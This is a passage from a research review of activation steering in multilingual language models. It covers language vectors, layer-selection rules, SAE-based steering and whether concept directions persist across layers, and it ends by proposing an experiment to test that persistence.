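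A direction can be present in a language without steering the model's output in that language, as happens with Bengali in Qwen3-8B. Directions from Bengali text increased the figurative share in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, but directions from other languages slightly lowered it in Bengali. When explicitly asked for a figure of speech, Qwen produced one only 20.8% of the time in Bengali, compared with 62.5% in English. Ministral-3-8B produced one 61.1% of the time in Bengali, and steering its Bengali output also worked better. Qwen therefore probably has trouble expressing the shared property in Bengali words.

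Steering also makes outputs less coherent. The share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with a coherence score below 2 out of 4 rose from 1.5% to 20.9%. How well steering works depends strongly on the layer. On 100 English prompts, steering towards metaphor at layer 14 raised the share of outputs with metaphor from 35.0% to 65.0%, but steering at layer 17 gave 40.5% and at layer 20 only 16.9%, less than without steering. The property may have less influence by layer 20, or the same relative strength may disrupt the model more there.

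### Language vectors on new tasks and languages

A direction for a language should also work whatever the text is about. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave models six solved examples in English followed by a question in another language. Their language vector is the average difference between the states for parallel texts in the two languages:

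$$v^{(j)} = \mathrm{mean}\left(h^{(j)}_{\text{target}} - h^{(j)}_{\text{English}}\right)$$

Adding it to the English examples moves them towards the language of the question. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy across 12 languages from 61.0% to 65.9%. Examples written in the target language gave 68.2%.

The vectors also worked on tasks other than the ones they were computed from. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, vectors from a sentence-inference task raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 73.6% to 77.0%, compared with 76.5% for vectors from the mathematics task itself. Transfers involving MSVAMP, another set of word problems, were less consistent. The successful transfers support a separable language component, since a vector that encoded arithmetic along with the language would probably not work on a different task.

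Replacing a language's vector with that of another language gives a more critical test. On MGSM with Llama, Kirtane and Huang rescaled all vectors to the same length and chose the settings by the same procedure:

| Vector added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 61.0% |
| the language's own | 65.9% |
| the nearest language's | 63.6% |
| random | 62.4% |
| the farthest language's | 62.1% |

Random vectors account for 1.4 of the 4.9 points gained, so part of the improvement is unrelated to language. The reported percentages imply 84 test questions per language, or about 1,000 in all, so the own-language vector's advantage over the nearest language's vector amounts to about 23 questions. For Basque, steering with the nearest language's vector, which came from Swahili, lowered accuracy below the unsteered level. The order of the averages is consistent with a language component that related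 languages partly share, but the differences are small.

Moving states in the opposite direction, towards English, can also help. Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, trained a vector to do this for prompts in other languages. One of their methods minimises the squared distance between the shifted state and the English one, and the best single vector for this is the average difference between the original and English states. Apart from its sign and scale, this vector is the same kind as Kirtane and Huang's. It raised Llama2-7B's accuracy on MGSM from 19.6% to 22.8% and Aya23-8B's from 32.6% to 35.7%. Since shifts towards and away from English can both raise accuracy, we can't tell from such gains which language the model works in. Mahmoud and colleagues' vectors transferred better between languages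 with similar representations, such as Japanese and Chinese, than between distant ones.

These results concern reuse across tasks and languages, not across layers. Kirtane and Huang chose the layer separately for each language, most often layer 5 for the mathematics tasks and layer 10 for sentence inference. At these depths, the vector probably affects how the model processes the examples more than which words it outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the best depth depends on the model, and that early layers work well in Aya23.

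### A rule for choosing the layer

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tries to predict from the hidden states alone where steering the output language will work. At each layer, it represents each of 21 languages by the average for that language minus the average for all the others. It then calculates the correlations between these vectors and takes the eigenvalues *λ* of the correlation matrix:

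$$f_\ell = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad s_\ell = 1 - f_\ell$$

The paper calls *s* "separability" and *f* "multilinguality", because *f* is high when one direction accounts for most of the correlation. Its rule is to steer where both are about 0.5, on the reasoning that an intervention needs enough shared structure to leave the content intact and enough difference between languages to select one.

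For residual-stream states, the rule selected layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B. The paper tested these predictions on translation and summarisation, using prompts in one language and a steering vector that pushed the output towards another. Output quality was highest near the selected layers (layers 13 and 15 in Llama). When the vector was for the prompt's own language, Llama's output improved the later the vector was applied, while Gemma's was better with early interventions.

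The name "multilinguality" is open to question. The paper defines each vector as a contrast between one language and the pooled text of all the others, so a weighted sum of the 21 vectors is exactly zero and they can't all point the same way. If half the languages lay at one end of an axis and half at the other, *f* would be 1. A high score may therefore mean that the languages differ mainly along one axis, such as Latin script against other scripts. The rule could still find good layers, though for a different reason than the paper gives. The paper also describes the threshold of 0.5 as an operational choice that may not be the best.

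The steering used SAE features, and the results depended on which SAEs they came from. The paper compares matching SAEs trained on English text and on text in all 21 languages. The multilingual SAEs gave better results on every measure in Gemma, with smaller gains in Llama. Steering with LLaMA-Scope, an existing set of SAEs for Llama, had almost no effect at any layer. Its features separated languages less well than the original hidden states did, so the SAEs failed to capture some of the language information in the model. Existing SAEs for Gemma did worse than the multilingual ones at layers 14 and 23 but sometimes matched or beat them at other layers.

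The vectors for layers 14 and 23 in Gemma both worked, but they came from separately trained dictionaries, so their success doesn't show that a direction persists between those layers. The English switch in Gemma-3-4B doesn't show persistence either, because each layer had its own vector, even though adding one vector changed the output language.

### Following a direction through the layers

Chang and colleagues come closest to directly measuring whether language directions persist across layers. They computed the axes that best separate 88 languages at layer 8 of XLM-R, then projected hidden states from other layers onto those axes. The languages stayed in nearly the same places from about layer 5 to layer 9, so the same axes distinguish languages across roughly a third of this 12-layer network. In the earlier layers and the last one, languages grouped more by script than by family, which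 suggests that the main axes change near both ends. However, this evidence comes from comparing plots, and XLM-R is an encoder. Chang and colleagues also shifted hidden states to change the predicted language, but they used each layer's own averages, so they did not test whether a vector from one layer works at another.

For models that generate text, *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) proposes that a few fixed coordinates of the hidden state control the output language from the middle layers to the end. In Llama2-13B, a small set of coordinates in the average hidden state changes sharply between layer 22 and the final layer, 40. The same coordinates stand out when the paper compares layers after 22 with layer 40. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the same coordinates would stand out in every comparison if the whole change took place in layer 40.

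The paper's intervention is more informative because it carries values from one layer to another. It takes the 400 coordinates that change most, about a tenth of the total in Llama2-7B, and overwrites them at a middle layer with a scaled-down copy of their average final-layer values for the target language. With 50 sentences per language to find the coordinates, this switched translations to the intended language at least as effectively overall as the neuron-based methods of Tang, Kojima and their colleagues, with a combined score for accuracy and translation quality of 16.6, against 15.1 and 7.8. Late-layer values can therefore influence the output when inserted at a middle layer. But the residual stream may simply carry them to the end, where they favour tokens in the target language, so the result doesn't show that the model's own middle-layer states use these coordinates for language.

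The coordinates are not purely about language either. Overwriting more of them switched the language more often but lowered translation quality. Chinese and Japanese share 193 of their 400 coordinates, and even pairs such as Japanese and French share at least 88, whereas two random sets would share about 39. Some of these coordinates may grow towards the end of the network for any text. Comparing the middle and final layers in the same way on English text would identify them.

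The studies that measure how concept directions change across layers don't compare languages. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, an independent preprint, Henry (2026) computed the directions of 17 concepts at each layer of 29 models. He divided the layers into zones around each peak in how well the concept separates two sets of sentences. The directions at the start and end of the main zone had an average cosine of 0.285. Noise in the estimates alone would have left it at about 0.970. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that directions related to risk-taking had a cosine of about 0.5 with the same directions two layers away, and close to that of random vectors eight layers away. One direction, for a risk-taking persona, kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers.

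These figures are evidence against geometric persistence but don't rule out readable persistence. In the example with (3, 0) and (3, 4), the direction rotated but the original component stayed intact. Similarly, later layers would produce a cosine of 0.285 if they kept the original difference and added a perpendicular one 3.4 times as long. Henry also found that removing a direction reduced the concept's separation by 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for random directions. He calls this a causal effect, but he measured the distance between hidden states, not changes in what the model writes, and he did not measure whether the directions last until the output.

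Neighbouring layers must be fairly compatible. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites a finding that models keep 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy when researchers delete a layer or swap two adjacent ones. The paper also notes that the tuned lens needs a separate correction at each layer, and takes this as a sign that directions move with depth. However, the lens would need these corrections even if the directions stayed the same, because the corrections also have to supply what later layers add.

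*Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a separate classifier for each of 16 languages at each layer and compared its direction with that of the English classifier at the same layer. For high-resource languages, the similarity often peaked in the middle layers and then fell slightly, as expected if concept directions converge across languages and then diverge. For languages such as Tamil and Telugu, it usually stayed below 0.3, though noisier estimates could partly explain this. These comparisons can't show whether a direction persists from layer to layer, since the English and German directions could rotate together and remain similar throughout.

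### The missing experiment

None of these studies follows one concept direction, computed from several languages, through the layers of a multilingual model that generates text. A suitable experiment could use translation prompts for a few hundred concepts, with input and output languages varied independently. For each concept and layer, the researcher would subtract each language's average and compute a direction from German, Dutch and Russian, keeping French and Chinese for testing. She would then compare every layer *j* with every later layer *k* in three ways:

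- Geometric: measure the cosine between the directions from layers *j* and *k*, with two halves of the data from the same layer as an upper limit.
- Readable: use the direction from layer *j* to recognise the concept in French and Chinese states at layer *k*.
- Causal: at layer *k*, exchange the component along one concept's layer-*j* direction for the same amount along another's, and check whether the answer changes concept but keeps its language.

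The causal test needs two comparisons, one with the directions computed at layer *k* and one with random directions of the same length. If exchanging flower for mountain at layer 28 works with layer-28 directions but not with those from layer 16, the concept's direction has rotated. If the layer-16 direction still identifies the concept at layer 28 but neither exchange changes the answer, the concept is still present but no longer used, as in the worked example. All three tests should cover both the French word's position and the last position, since the concept reaches them at different depths.

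The same prompts could be used to find language directions. Varying the input language while the output stays Chinese gives a direction for the input language, and varying the output language while the input stays French gives one for the output language. To see at which layer the output direction begins to favour particular words, the researcher could compare it with the rows of the unembedding at every layer, as *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) does with language classifiers. With so many pairs of layers, some large drops in similarity would occur by chance. *Representations in Motion* (2026) accounts for this in a related measurement by shuffling the labels 10,000 times and recomputing the largest drop between early and late layers each time.
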